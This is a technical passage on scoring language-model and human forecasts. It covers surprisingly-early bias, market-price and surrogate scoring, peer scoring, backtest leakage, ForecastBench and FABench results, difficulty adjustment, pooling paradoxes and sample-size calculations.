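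Hoga and Lehmann looked for this pattern on Metaculus, which awards points soon after an outcome is known. They compared 775 events with fixed dates and 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline, leaving out events whose deadlines had not passed. Among events given a 25% probability, 23.2% of those with fixed dates happened, compared with 17.1% of those that could happen at any time. The difference remained after they adjusted for topic and compared forecasts by the same person.

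The result is consistent with impatience but does not prove it. Questions about events that can happen at any time are often about change, such as whether a leader will leave office. People who generally expect too much change would produce the same gap, and adjusting for topic would not remove it if the wording of the questions caused it.

Impatient forecasters state probabilities that are too high, but scoring every forecast that has already settled makes probabilities look too low, which is surprisingly-early bias. In an unfiltered dataset, the two effects could cancel and make exaggerated forecasts appear well calibrated.

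A language model can learn the same exaggeration even without discounting later rewards. If developers reward it as outcomes arrive and end training before the late ones are known, the late outcomes have no weight in its training.

### Asking for probabilities at several dates

Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask when the event will happen as well as whether it will. A model could state separate probabilities that the event will happen within three, six, nine and twelve months. The evaluator can then score each answer when its deadline passes.

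For the 200 events in the example, an honest forecaster would have stated 10.6% for six months and 20% for twelve. All 200 forecasts have passed the six-month deadline, and on average 21.1 of the events had happened by then, which matches the 10.6%. The evaluator can also check the twelve-month claim on the 100 older forecasts. Every forecast can therefore be scored on at least one deadline, and the evaluator does not have to estimate weights or guess how pending claims will settle.

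The evaluator should still wait until each claim's deadline to score it, even if the outcome is known earlier. Suppose a model gives forecasts that an event will happen within three, six, nine and twelve months. If the event happens in month two, all four claims become true at once. If the evaluator scores them all immediately, the bias returns, because the same claims about events that have not happened cannot be scored as false until their deadlines pass.

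Each dated claim should also be rewarded at its own deadline. Hoga and Lehmann show that forecasters who are rewarded when the event happens can gain by misreporting, even if they must report a whole distribution. They consider a score that adds up the Brier penalties over all dates. Suppose a forecaster is certain that an event will happen within a year, thinks it equally likely at any time, and values a reward at the end of the year at 61% of an immediate one. The forecaster's best report for the first six months is then 56% instead of 50%. Rewarding each claim at its deadline removes the advantage of misreporting, because the reward then arrives on the same day whether the outcome is "yes" or "no".

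If an evaluator's cut-off falls between two of the forecast dates, the stated probabilities do not show how much of the risk lies before the cut-off. Yanagisawa's censored scores then require knowing the true distribution in order to divide the interval correctly. Using more dates narrows the intervals but does not add evidence in proportion. Four claims about each of 200 events are much less informative than 800 independent claims, because an event that happens in month two settles all four claims about it.

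Early claims also test only the early part of a forecast. A model could be right about the first six months and badly wrong about the next six. Jonkers and colleagues prove that censored scores can identify the true distribution only over the period covered by the evaluator's follow-up. If follow-up lasts two years, two models that agree about those years but differ about the fifth will have the same expected score.

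## Can a forecast be scored before its outcome is known?

If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2031, an evaluator who waits for the deadline will learn the result years after developers have replaced the model. To get an answer sooner, the evaluator can score the forecast against a stand-in outcome, such as a market price or a provisional verdict. The evaluator can also check whether the model's forecasts are consistent with each other, or ask it to forecast already settled events as if from a past date.

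### Market prices

If a prediction-market contract pays $1 when an event happens, we can read its price as the traders' joint estimate of the event's probability. Let q be that price and p the model's stated probability. If q is the true probability given everything that the model and the traders know, the expected Brier score is, as shown earlier,

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The evaluator can calculate the expected Brier score on the day of the forecast by treating the market price q as the probability that the claim is true. For a forecast p of 80% and a price of 70%, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. The evaluator can also plot the average price in each group of a reliability diagram instead of the share of true claims, and compute AUROC by counting each claim as true with weight q and false with weight 1 − q. Using prices also removes some of the noise. A forecaster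 who states 50% for twenty claims priced at 50% has no calibration gap, whereas chance would usually produce one once the claims settled.

The assumption fails when the forecaster knows more than the market. Suppose the price is 50%, but a forecaster has read a court filing that traders missed. The filing raises the true probability to 90%. A second forecaster copies the price.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Brier score estimated from the price |
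|---|---|---|
| 90%, from the filing | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 50%, copied from the market | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The price-based score ranks the copier first. In general, if r is the true probability given everything both sides know and q is the price the copier states, a forecaster who states r beats the copier by (r − q)² on average when scored against the real outcome, but loses by the same amount when scored against the price.

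Scoring against a later price can correct this. If the filing becomes public the following week and the price rises to 90%, the informed forecaster's estimated score is 0.09 and the copier's is 0.25, as they should be. A later price is a fair substitute if its average, given what the forecaster knew, equals the true probability. This method cannot reward knowledge that stays private until the event settles.

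### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) scored pending forecasts against the crowd's forecasts. Every two weeks it released 1,000 questions, some from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and others from databases of economic, political and other events. Each database question asked for forecasts for eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. Until a market question settled, the benchmark scored each forecast every night by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Once the question settled, it used the outcome instead.

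That provisional score leaves out the term q(1 − q). This doesn't change how forecasters rank on the same question, because the term is the same for all of them. But it makes pending forecasts look better than settled ones. A forecaster who agrees with a price of 50% scores 0 while the question is pending and 0.25 once it settles. If two forecasters have different shares of pending questions, their average scores are not comparable unless the evaluator adds the term back.

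The rule seems to have changed since then. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) reproduced the superforecasters' published market score of 75.6 on the Brier Index from their 57 settled market questions alone, which suggests that pending market questions no longer count. The benchmark still uses the market price in scoring, to adjust for the difficulty of each question.

Copying is a concern because the benchmark gave many of the models a market price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. At the time, GPT-4.5 was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

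Dominus calculated that submitting the market price from the prompt unchanged would earn 70.93 on the Brier Index. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

These results support using market prices as stand-ins for outcomes when scoring most models, since few seem to have information that the market price lacks. The method is least reliable for the best forecasters. On their 57 settled questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price on the day their forecasts were due. If they knew everything the traders knew and their lead of 0.017 came from additional knowledge, scoring them against that day's price would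 have put them 0.017 behind a forecaster who copied it.

### Correcting a noisy early label

Sometimes an evaluator has an early verdict on the event itself. A quick review of a proof may precede a formal check by months, and a statistics office may revise its first estimate of economic growth. Suppose the early verdict is "yes" for 10% of false claims and "no" for 20% of true ones. If the evaluator treats these verdicts as outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look 14 points overconfident on claims it gives an 80% chance of being true, because those claims will get a "yes" only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66% of the time.

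Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to remove this bias when the error rates are known. The idea is to choose a score for each label so that the scores average out to the true one. Write a for the false-yes rate and b for the false-no rate. Let S₁ and S₀ be the Brier penalties the forecast would get if the claim were true or false, and let T₁ and T₀ be the surrogate penalties for a label of "yes" or "no". The surrogate penalties have to satisfy

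(1 − b)T₁ + bT₀ = S₁ and aT₁ + (1 − a)T₀ = S₀.

Solving the two equations gives

T₁ = [(1 − a)S₁ − bS₀]/(1 − a − b) and T₀ = [(1 − b)S₀ − aS₁]/(1 − a − b).

For a forecast of 80%, S₁ is 0.04 and S₀ is 0.64. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a "yes" label gives a penalty of (0.036 − 0.128)/0.7 = −0.131, and a "no" label gives (0.512 − 0.004)/0.7 = 0.726. If the claim is true, the average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726 = 0.04. If it is false, the average is 0.1 × (−0.131) + 0.9 × 0.726 = 0.64. Both averages match the true Brier penalties, so the surrogate score is also strictly proper.

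Only the average over many claims is meaningful, because a negative Brier penalty makes no sense for a single claim. The correction also adds noise, because it divides the difference between the two penalties by 1 − a − b, which here increases it from 0.60 to 0.86. If the error rates a and b add up to 1, the label contains no information about the outcome and the formula divides by zero.

Among questions with the same true outcome, the early label must be equally likely to be wrong whatever the forecast was. This condition fails if the label comes from a language model that has read the forecaster's reasoning or tends to make the same mistakes as the forecaster.

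An evaluator can estimate the error rates by comparing early labels with final outcomes on older claims. But if the evaluator assumes a false-no rate of 20% when the actual rate is 30%, the average penalty for a true claim stated at 80% is 0.126 instead of 0.04. A forecaster who believes a claim is 80% likely to be true would then get the best expected score by stating about 69%.

Liu and Chen also consider the case where the evaluator has no outcomes, only reports from several people. In principle, three independent reports on each claim are enough to estimate the three unknowns (the base rate and the two error rates) from how often one, two or all three reports are "yes". A mirror-image solution, in which everyone tends to report the opposite of the truth, fits these figures equally well, so the evaluator also needs to know whether true or false claims are more common. In tests on seven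 sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked reports in much the same order as scores based on the real outcomes.

AUROC also suffers from noisy labels, although it keeps models in the right order. Let u be the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and v the share of "no" labels that are wrong. Some of the pairs that AUROC compares then contain two true claims or two false ones, and their order is a coin toss. Others are reversed. Together these errors pull AUROC towards one half:

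measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − u − v)(true AUROC − 0.5).

With the error rates above and a base rate of 50%, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. With a base rate of 10%, it becomes 0.63, because more than half of the "yes" labels are wrong. Two models scored on the same claims and labels are affected equally, but comparisons between sets of claims with different base rates need a correction.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

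Without a market or an early label, the evaluator can compare each forecast with those of other forecasters. Proxy scoring uses a proper rule such as the Brier score to measure how far each forecast is from the group's average. In reciprocal scoring, each group of participants earns more the closer its median forecast is to a reference group's median.

Both methods give forecasters a reason to predict what others will say. A forecaster who believes 90% but expects the others to average 70% gets the best expected proxy score by stating 70%. Honest reporting gives the best expected score only for forecasters who expect the group's average to match their own belief.

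*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews the experiments. In one on low-probability events, forecasts were significantly more accurate with proxy scoring than with no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as when people were rewarded by the Brier score. In another, people forecast the box-office revenue of Australian films and earned more for being close to the median. They did better than random guessing but much worse than they did on other questions scored against real outcomes, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

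The main test of reciprocal scoring is a 2021 study by Karger and others, in which 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring or no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no reward. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than those under proper scoring, but chance could explain the difference. Participants spent as much time and consulted as many sources under reciprocal scoring as under proper scoring.

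However, the participants predicted the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, not those of another group like their own. Lehmann points out that people who trust such a team to be close to the truth have a stronger incentive to be honest. The study is therefore little evidence about groups of equals, who may find it easier to settle on a shared answer. In an experiment with a related method called peer prediction, players quickly learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful.

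Language models can give similar forecasts without any coordination. Ten copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so scoring each against the average of the others would reward their shared errors. Different models trained on similar text may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

Peer scores may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for measuring calibration. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used five peer scoring methods, including proxy and surrogate scoring, to pick out the top forecasters in 14 human datasets before looking at any outcomes. Averaging those forecasters' predictions gave significantly better Brier and log scores than four existing methods of combining all forecasters' predictions. The results did not differ significantly among the five peer scoring methods.

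Checking a random sample of claims avoids these problems when checking is possible but expensive. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a US defence research programme that wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 social-science publications but planned to repeat only about 250 of the studies. If every study has the same chance of selection, the average score on the checked studies is an unbiased estimate of the average on all of them, and honest forecasts remain optimal. The selection must be unpredictable, because forecasters who can guess which studies will be checked may neglect the rest. The method suits replications and proofs, but not forecasts of events in 2031, which cannot be checked early.

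### Estimating accuracy from the confidences

If a model's stated probabilities are correct, their average is the expected share of true claims, and the average of p(1 − p) is the expected Brier score. Both can be calculated before any outcome is known. For the 87 conjectures, these estimates would have been 61.7% and 0.225, but the actual values were 10.3% and 0.351.

The estimates failed because they assume calibration, which is the property under test. An expected calibration error calculated the same way would be zero for any model, however overconfident. The model could improve its estimated Brier score by exaggerating its confidence, since p(1 − p) falls as p approaches 0 or 1. A model that stated 100% for every conjecture would have had a perfect estimated score of 0.

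The method is useful once an evaluator has established the model's calibration by other means. If the model's 70% forecasts have come true 70% of the time on several hundred similar questions, the evaluator can estimate how many of its pending 70% forecasts will come true. The reliability of that estimate depends on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones.

### Consistency between forecasts

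An evaluator can detect some errors in a model's forecasts before the outcome is known. Suppose a model states a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't. Whatever happens, one forecast will receive a Brier penalty of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Stating 50% for both would give a total of 0.50, so the inconsistency makes the total penalty 0.02 higher than it needed to be.

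Similar tests apply to any set of logically connected claims. The probability that an event happens by December cannot be lower than the probability that it happens by June. Half of the 1,000 questions in Karger and colleagues' design were pairs of ordinary questions, and models had to forecast all four combinations of "yes" and "no". The four probabilities should total 100%. The chance that both events happen, plus the chance that only the first does, should equal the model's separate forecast for the first.

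Passing these tests shows only that the forecasts are consistent with each other. If the model in the conjecture study had also stated its chance of failing on each problem, and had always given 100% minus its stated chance of success, it would have passed perfectly even though its confidence was 51 points too high. A failed test is more informative because it shows that at least one forecast is wrong.

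### How forecasts change over time

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that uses repeated forecasts of the same event. Suppose a forecast changes from p to p′. They call (p′ − p)² the movement and measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (1 − 2p)(p′ − p).

Forecasters who use information correctly cannot expect their next forecast to be higher or lower than their current one, because they would already have made that change. The revisions p′ − p should therefore average zero at each value of p, which implies that movement and uncertainty reduction should be equal on average.

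Suppose 100 forecasts start at 80%, and a month later half have risen to 90% and half have fallen to 70%. The average movement is 0.01, which equals the fall in average uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.15. If all 100 had fallen to 70%, movement would still be 0.01, but uncertainty would have risen by 0.05. The excess movement of 0.06 shows that the forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%. Either the early forecasts were too high or the later ones were too low.

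At p = 50%, the right-hand side of the formula is zero whatever the revision, so the test cannot detect a drift that starts there. Drifts from different starting points can also cancel. If there are equal numbers of 20% and 80% forecasts, and both groups rise by five points on average, their effects on the total cancel. Evaluators should therefore check the average revision for each starting probability as well as the overall total.

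A forecaster who states 90% for everything and never revises it passes the test, because movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. A forecaster who moves from 20% to 10% or 30% on a coin toss also passes. The test depends on what actually happens only at the last step, when the event settles and p′ becomes the outcome y. The excess for that step is (p − y)² − p(1 − p), the actual Brier penalty minus the one the forecaster expected. It averages 0.126 for the conjectures, but nobody could have calculated that on 12 August.

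### How backtests leak answers

In a backtest, a model forecasts from a past date, so the real outcomes are already available. The difficulty is making sure the model has no access to information from after that date.

A question can reveal its own answer. Suppose a set of settled questions, compiled in 2026, asks whether astronomers will confirm life on another planet before 2040. The answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not have been settled yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers. Questions that a program writes from news reports of an outcome can also contain the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) cites a set called OpenForesight, in which more than 40% of the selected questions did so until its developers edited them.

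Search is another source of leaks. A search engine can restrict results to pages dated before the forecast, but those pages may contain newer text or a sidebar with current headlines. Even if all the text is old, the search engine may rank a page highly because of later events. For example, a search for possible election candidates may list the eventual winner's early interviews first, hinting at the result.

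Filtering can introduce its own bias. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Agentic Time Machine, whose filter has access to the correct answer. The filter withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

Finally, a model may have learned the answer in training. Developers usually state a cutoff date for their training data, but Karger and colleagues warn that these dates can be inaccurate and that later training may add newer information. This type of leak makes a backtest look better without leaving a trace in the search results.

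### FABench

Wang and colleagues designed the FABench benchmark to limit these leaks. Its first release has 287 yes-or-no questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026. For regular events such as company earnings, a fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier data. One question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter.

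The models can search an archive of about 20 million news pages, all saved before 1 July, and old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. They can also search the live web, where a separate language model screens each page for later information without seeing the question or its answer. In the runs that used only web search, the screener withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found only 14 that the screener had let through despite signs of later information.

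The results use the Brier Index of Kučinskas and colleagues, which the table converts back to Brier scores for five of the eight models that could search:

| Model | No search | Archive only | Archive and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.233 |

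The answer was "yes" for 62% of the questions, so always stating 62% would have scored 0.236. Searching improved all eight models, and searching the archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain. The archive contains nothing saved after the forecast date, so this is good evidence that most of the improvement did not come from leaks. However, in an earlier run with a smaller search budget and questions posed as of 1 March, the archive made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash slightly worse on one set of 232 questions.

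GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058, and Claude Opus 5.5 had an ECE of 0.110. With 287 questions divided evenly into ten groups across the confidence scale, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.06, so GPT-6 Astra's result is compatible with good calibration.

On 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, six models scored from 1.8 points below the market to 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index. Without search, every model scored below the market. A lead of two or three points on so few questions could easily be chance, and 19 of the contracts had slightly different rules from the matching questions. Tao and colleagues found that the market clearly outperformed four other models on a larger set of questions.

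The evidence against leaks from training is weaker. Most of the models came out after 1 July, and several developers do not state a training cutoff. Wang and colleagues argue that none of the models seems to have learned the outcomes, since without search the best scored only five points above a constant forecast of 50%. But a model that had learned 10 of the 287 answers and gave 50% for the rest would beat that constant forecast by less than one point, so this check could miss a small leak.

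The choice of questions also depends partly on the answers. For five of the nine subject areas, including sports and health, the program that wrote the questions could search the open web after the events had happened. Every question had to settle by mid-September, although some had later deadlines. One asked whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early that month, but if it had not done so by mid-September, the question would have been left out of the set because it was still pending. Questions with these later deadlines bring back surprisingly-early bias.

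The backtest could still detect errors that a comparison with other forecasters would have missed. One question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability of 72% to 99%, in line with the industry forecasts they found. The film earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. An evaluator who had used those forecasts in place of the outcome would have given the most confident models the best scores.

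## Can scores be compared across questions, waiting times and models?

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 25 questions in each of six topics. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sports. Always stating 50% scores 0.25, so GPT-5 did better than that on geopolitics and worse on sports. The questions themselves may explain much of the difference. All four models picked the right side on 84% to 88% of the geopolitics questions. If 84% of those questions had the same answer, a forecaster who gave that answer a probability of 84% every time would have scored 0.13.

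Comparing models on the same questions removes this problem, but others remain. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had put at least 50% on every answer it chose, its score could not have exceeded 0.34. The most likely explanation is that the scoring treated some of its confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes". The paper's examples include one "no" with a stated confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85, which suggests that the models sometimes gave their confidence in "no" and sometimes the probability of "yes".

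### Base rates and paired differences

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) give each score a reference point. They asked six models, without access to search or market prices, for probabilities on 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the roughly half of the questions that settled after June 2025, always stating the base rate would have scored 0.216.

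| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

All six models score better than a constant forecast of 50%, but one scores worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, and another is indistinguishable from that forecast.

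To compare two models, Li and colleagues subtract one model's penalty from the other's on each question that both answered, then average the differences. The older model, Opus 4.1, has a lower penalty than Opus 4.6 by an average of 0.009. This paired difference is statistically significant, even though the models' separate 95% intervals overlap (0.173 to 0.193 for Opus 4.1 and 0.181 to 0.203 for Opus 4.6). Pairing helps because a surprising outcome raises both models' penalties, so much of the noise cancels.

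Scores varied more by topic than by model version. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, a gap more than ten times the difference between the two Opus models. A modest change in the mix of topics could therefore hide the effect of an upgrade or be mistaken for it.

Li and colleagues divided their questions by date and intended the later ones to postdate every Claude model's training data, but they list training cutoffs of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Those models' training data may therefore include some of the outcomes. That would have helped the newer versions, so it can't explain why they didn't improve.

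### The same forecaster at three lead times

Forecasting also gets easier as the outcome approaches. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster initially gives each of many events a 50% chance. A month later, the forecaster gives half of them an 80% chance and the other half 20%. Shortly before the outcomes are known, each event has a forecast of either 95% or 5%.

| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Log score (nats) | ECE | AUROC |
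|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.95 |

The forecaster is equally good throughout but has more information later. A model tested a day ahead will therefore tend to do better than one tested a month ahead on proper scores and AUROC. Calibration error stays at zero in this example, which is an advantage when lead times differ, but it also means that calibration error does not reflect the added information.

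Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, observed the effect in Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Models forecast each event several times, each time after half of the remaining wait has passed. All models receive the same news and current market prices. Both the models' and the market's Brier scores generally improved as the outcome approached. Several leading models scored better than the market far in advance, but the market scored better close to the outcome because traders reacted faster to breaking news.

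Yang and colleagues use the market price at the time of each forecast as a moving baseline, since it indicates how predictable the event was at that point. They also exclude forecasts from the last three hours, when access to live information matters more than reasoning. On 1,367 events, GPT-5 then scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of about 0.006. The models had seen the price, so this tests whether they could improve on it. In ForecastGym, where they had not seen it, the market scored clearly better.

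Scores at different lead times are not equivalent, even when each forecast is compared with the market price at that time. If the price is 99% and the event happens, a forecast can improve on the market's squared error by at most 0.0001, so differences from the market shrink towards zero as the question nears resolution. An average over all lead times therefore depends on how many late forecasts it includes.

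Yang and colleagues define lead time as the time between a forecast and the event's settlement. This suits sports, which supplied 76% of their events. But for events that can happen at any time before a deadline, this definition reintroduces surprisingly-early bias, so evaluators should measure lead time to the deadline instead.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench has to compare forecasters who answered different questions. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it uses the market's own Brier penalty as the measure of difficulty. Dominus reconstructed the calculation for the superforecasters as of 11 August 2026:

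| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Average Brier penalty on their 57 settled market questions | 0.0830 |
| Subtract the market's average penalty on those questions | 0.1003 |
| Adjusted score | −0.0173 |
| Add the market's average penalty on all market questions | 0.0769 |
| Rescaled score | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index, (1 − √0.0596) × 100 | 75.6 |

For questions drawn from databases, which have no market price, the benchmark fits each penalty as the sum of one term for the forecaster and one for the question. Suppose forecaster A beats B by 0.02 on questions they both answered, and B beats C by 0.01 on later questions. The method then estimates that A is 0.03 better than C, even if A and C answered no questions in common. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and share no questions with GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two therefore depends entirely on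 intermediate models that link them through shared questions.

Each link adds to the total uncertainty. The linking models may also get worse as their training data ages. If a linking model's penalties rise for that reason, the method will partly attribute the rise to harder questions and overrate the newer models. ForecastBench limits this bias by dropping models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

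Subtracting the market's penalty assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market doesn't depend on difficulty. Dominus found that when the market's penalty rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only 0.067. An average forecaster whose questions were that much harder would therefore gain about 0.033 in adjusted score, almost twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. The superforecasters seem to have gained nothing from their mix of questions, since correcting for it moves their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

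The final index also changes when the pool of questions changes. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because the average market penalty that the benchmark adds back rose by 37%. Published values of the index are comparable only if they come from the same date.

### Superforecasters from 2024 against models from 2026

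The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that a system from Cassi AI had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On 11 August, the latest date with figures for both, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, a gap of about 0.005 in adjusted Brier scores. Dominus's intervals for the two imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that gap, so it is weak evidence that either is better. The Forecasting Research Institute also describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Its test of equal accuracy found no significant difference for Cassi (p = 0.41), which does not prove that none exists.

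Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) objects that the comparison isn't head-to-head. The superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, under time pressure and without working in teams. AI developers now face different questions, and they know the templates and data sources behind the questions drawn from databases. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. But the Forecasting Research Institute concedes the main point and says its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

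Good Judgment itself also overinterprets the figures. It converted the April index values, 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system, into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. But the superforecasters' actual Brier score was 0.083. The adjustment produced the lower figure of 0.039, and the percentage depends on the average penalty added back. With August's average penalty, the same gap of 0.020 would have made the AI's error 33% larger.

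Critics also object that models can do well by copying the market. If a system submits the market price on the due date, its adjusted score is zero whatever questions it receives. On 11 August an adjusted score of zero corresponded to 72.3 on the index, and 239 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better, so copying the market can look like forecasting skill. The adjustment does not favour the copier over anyone who answered the same questions, because it subtracts the same penalty from all their scores. *Beyond Brier* points out that such a subtraction can change a ranking only if forecasters answered different questions.

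Paleka and colleagues propose measuring a system's edge over the crowd, so that a system that copies the crowd shows no edge. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a comparison of this kind on 400 ForecastBench questions. The baseline used the crowd's estimate for market questions and past frequencies for the others. Of the systems compared, only the paper's own beat the baseline significantly.

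### Errors that pooling hides

Combining different kinds of question can make all three families of measures misleading. For example, a forecaster can have a better Brier score than another on every kind of question but a worse score overall. Suppose forecaster A scores 0.05 on easy questions and 0.22 on hard ones, while forecaster B scores 0.07 and 0.24. If 80% of A's questions are hard and 80% of B's are easy, A's overall score is 0.186 and B's is 0.104.

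AUROC can rise because the set contains both easy and hard questions. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for each of 100 school exercises and 20% for each of 100 research problems, and it answers 80 of the exercises and 20 of the research problems correctly. The pooled AUROC is 0.80, but within each group the stated confidences are all tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. The pooled score reflects only the model's ability to tell exercises from research problems, which most users could do themselves.

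Calibration errors on different topics can cancel when the results are pooled. Suppose a model states 70% for 100 claims about elections, of which 85 are true, and 70% for 100 claims about medicine, of which 55 are true. The ECE is 0.15 for each topic but zero for the pooled claims. The pooled Brier score is 0.21, the same as the expected score of a calibrated forecaster who always states 70%, so it doesn't reveal the errors either. Stating 85% for the election claims and 55% for the medical claims would have lowered it to 0.1875.

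Evaluators can avoid these errors by calculating each measure within each group and averaging the results with weights chosen in advance, but this makes each sample smaller. With 25 questions spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.2. GPT-5's ECE on Karkar and Chopra's six topics ranged from 0.09 to 0.26, so those figures are weak evidence of which topics it is better calibrated on.

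### An agent that states its chance of success at every step

Pooling causes more trouble when an AI agent makes many forecasts about one outcome. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state after every action the probability that it would complete the task. All the forecasts in an attempt share one outcome, which is whether that attempt succeeded. The main test used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks, and included several attempts at each task.

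An agent's stated confidence can be higher in successful attempts than in failed ones for three reasons: the task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the step's position in the attempt may itself help predict the outcome. Before training, 20.1% of attempts succeeded, but they contributed only about 5.7% of the steps, so failed attempts lasted roughly four times as long on average. Late steps therefore come mostly from failures. A formula that lowers confidence with each step and uses no information about the task had a higher AUROC over all steps than the agent's stated confidence.

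Hathidara separates these effects by restricting which steps AUROC compares. Using only the first three steps removes nearly all the advantage of counting steps. Averaging confidence within each task isolates the agent's judgement of which tasks it can do. To isolate its judgement of how an attempt is going, Hathidara compares attempts at the same task. The table shows the training reward that produced the highest pooled AUROC, a Brier reward with an added term for varied confidence.

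| Comparison, first three steps | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts pooled | 0.689 | 0.790 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.897 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.661 |

The agent's apparent gain in telling good attempts from bad ones, shown in the last row, may come entirely from a change in which tasks were counted. This AUROC can be calculated only for tasks with both a success and a failure. There were 20 such tasks before training and a different set of 15 after. On the seven tasks that qualified both times, AUROC fell by 0.092, with a 95% interval from −0.262 to 0.062. Hathidara concludes that training in ALFWorld mainly taught the agent to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In a second game, TextWorld, AUROC between attempts at the same task did rise, by 0.070 over the first three steps.

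The other measures improved far more. Over all steps, the same reward lowered ECE from 0.419 to 0.054 and the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.044. Always stating 5.7% would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. About 95% of the improvement in the Brier score could therefore have come from learning to state that one number, as Hathidara also warns.

### How many questions are enough?

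The superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench was about 0.017. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' Brier penalties has that average and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. With n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.2/√n. For 0.017 to equal two standard errors,

n = (2 × 0.2/0.017)² ≈ 550.
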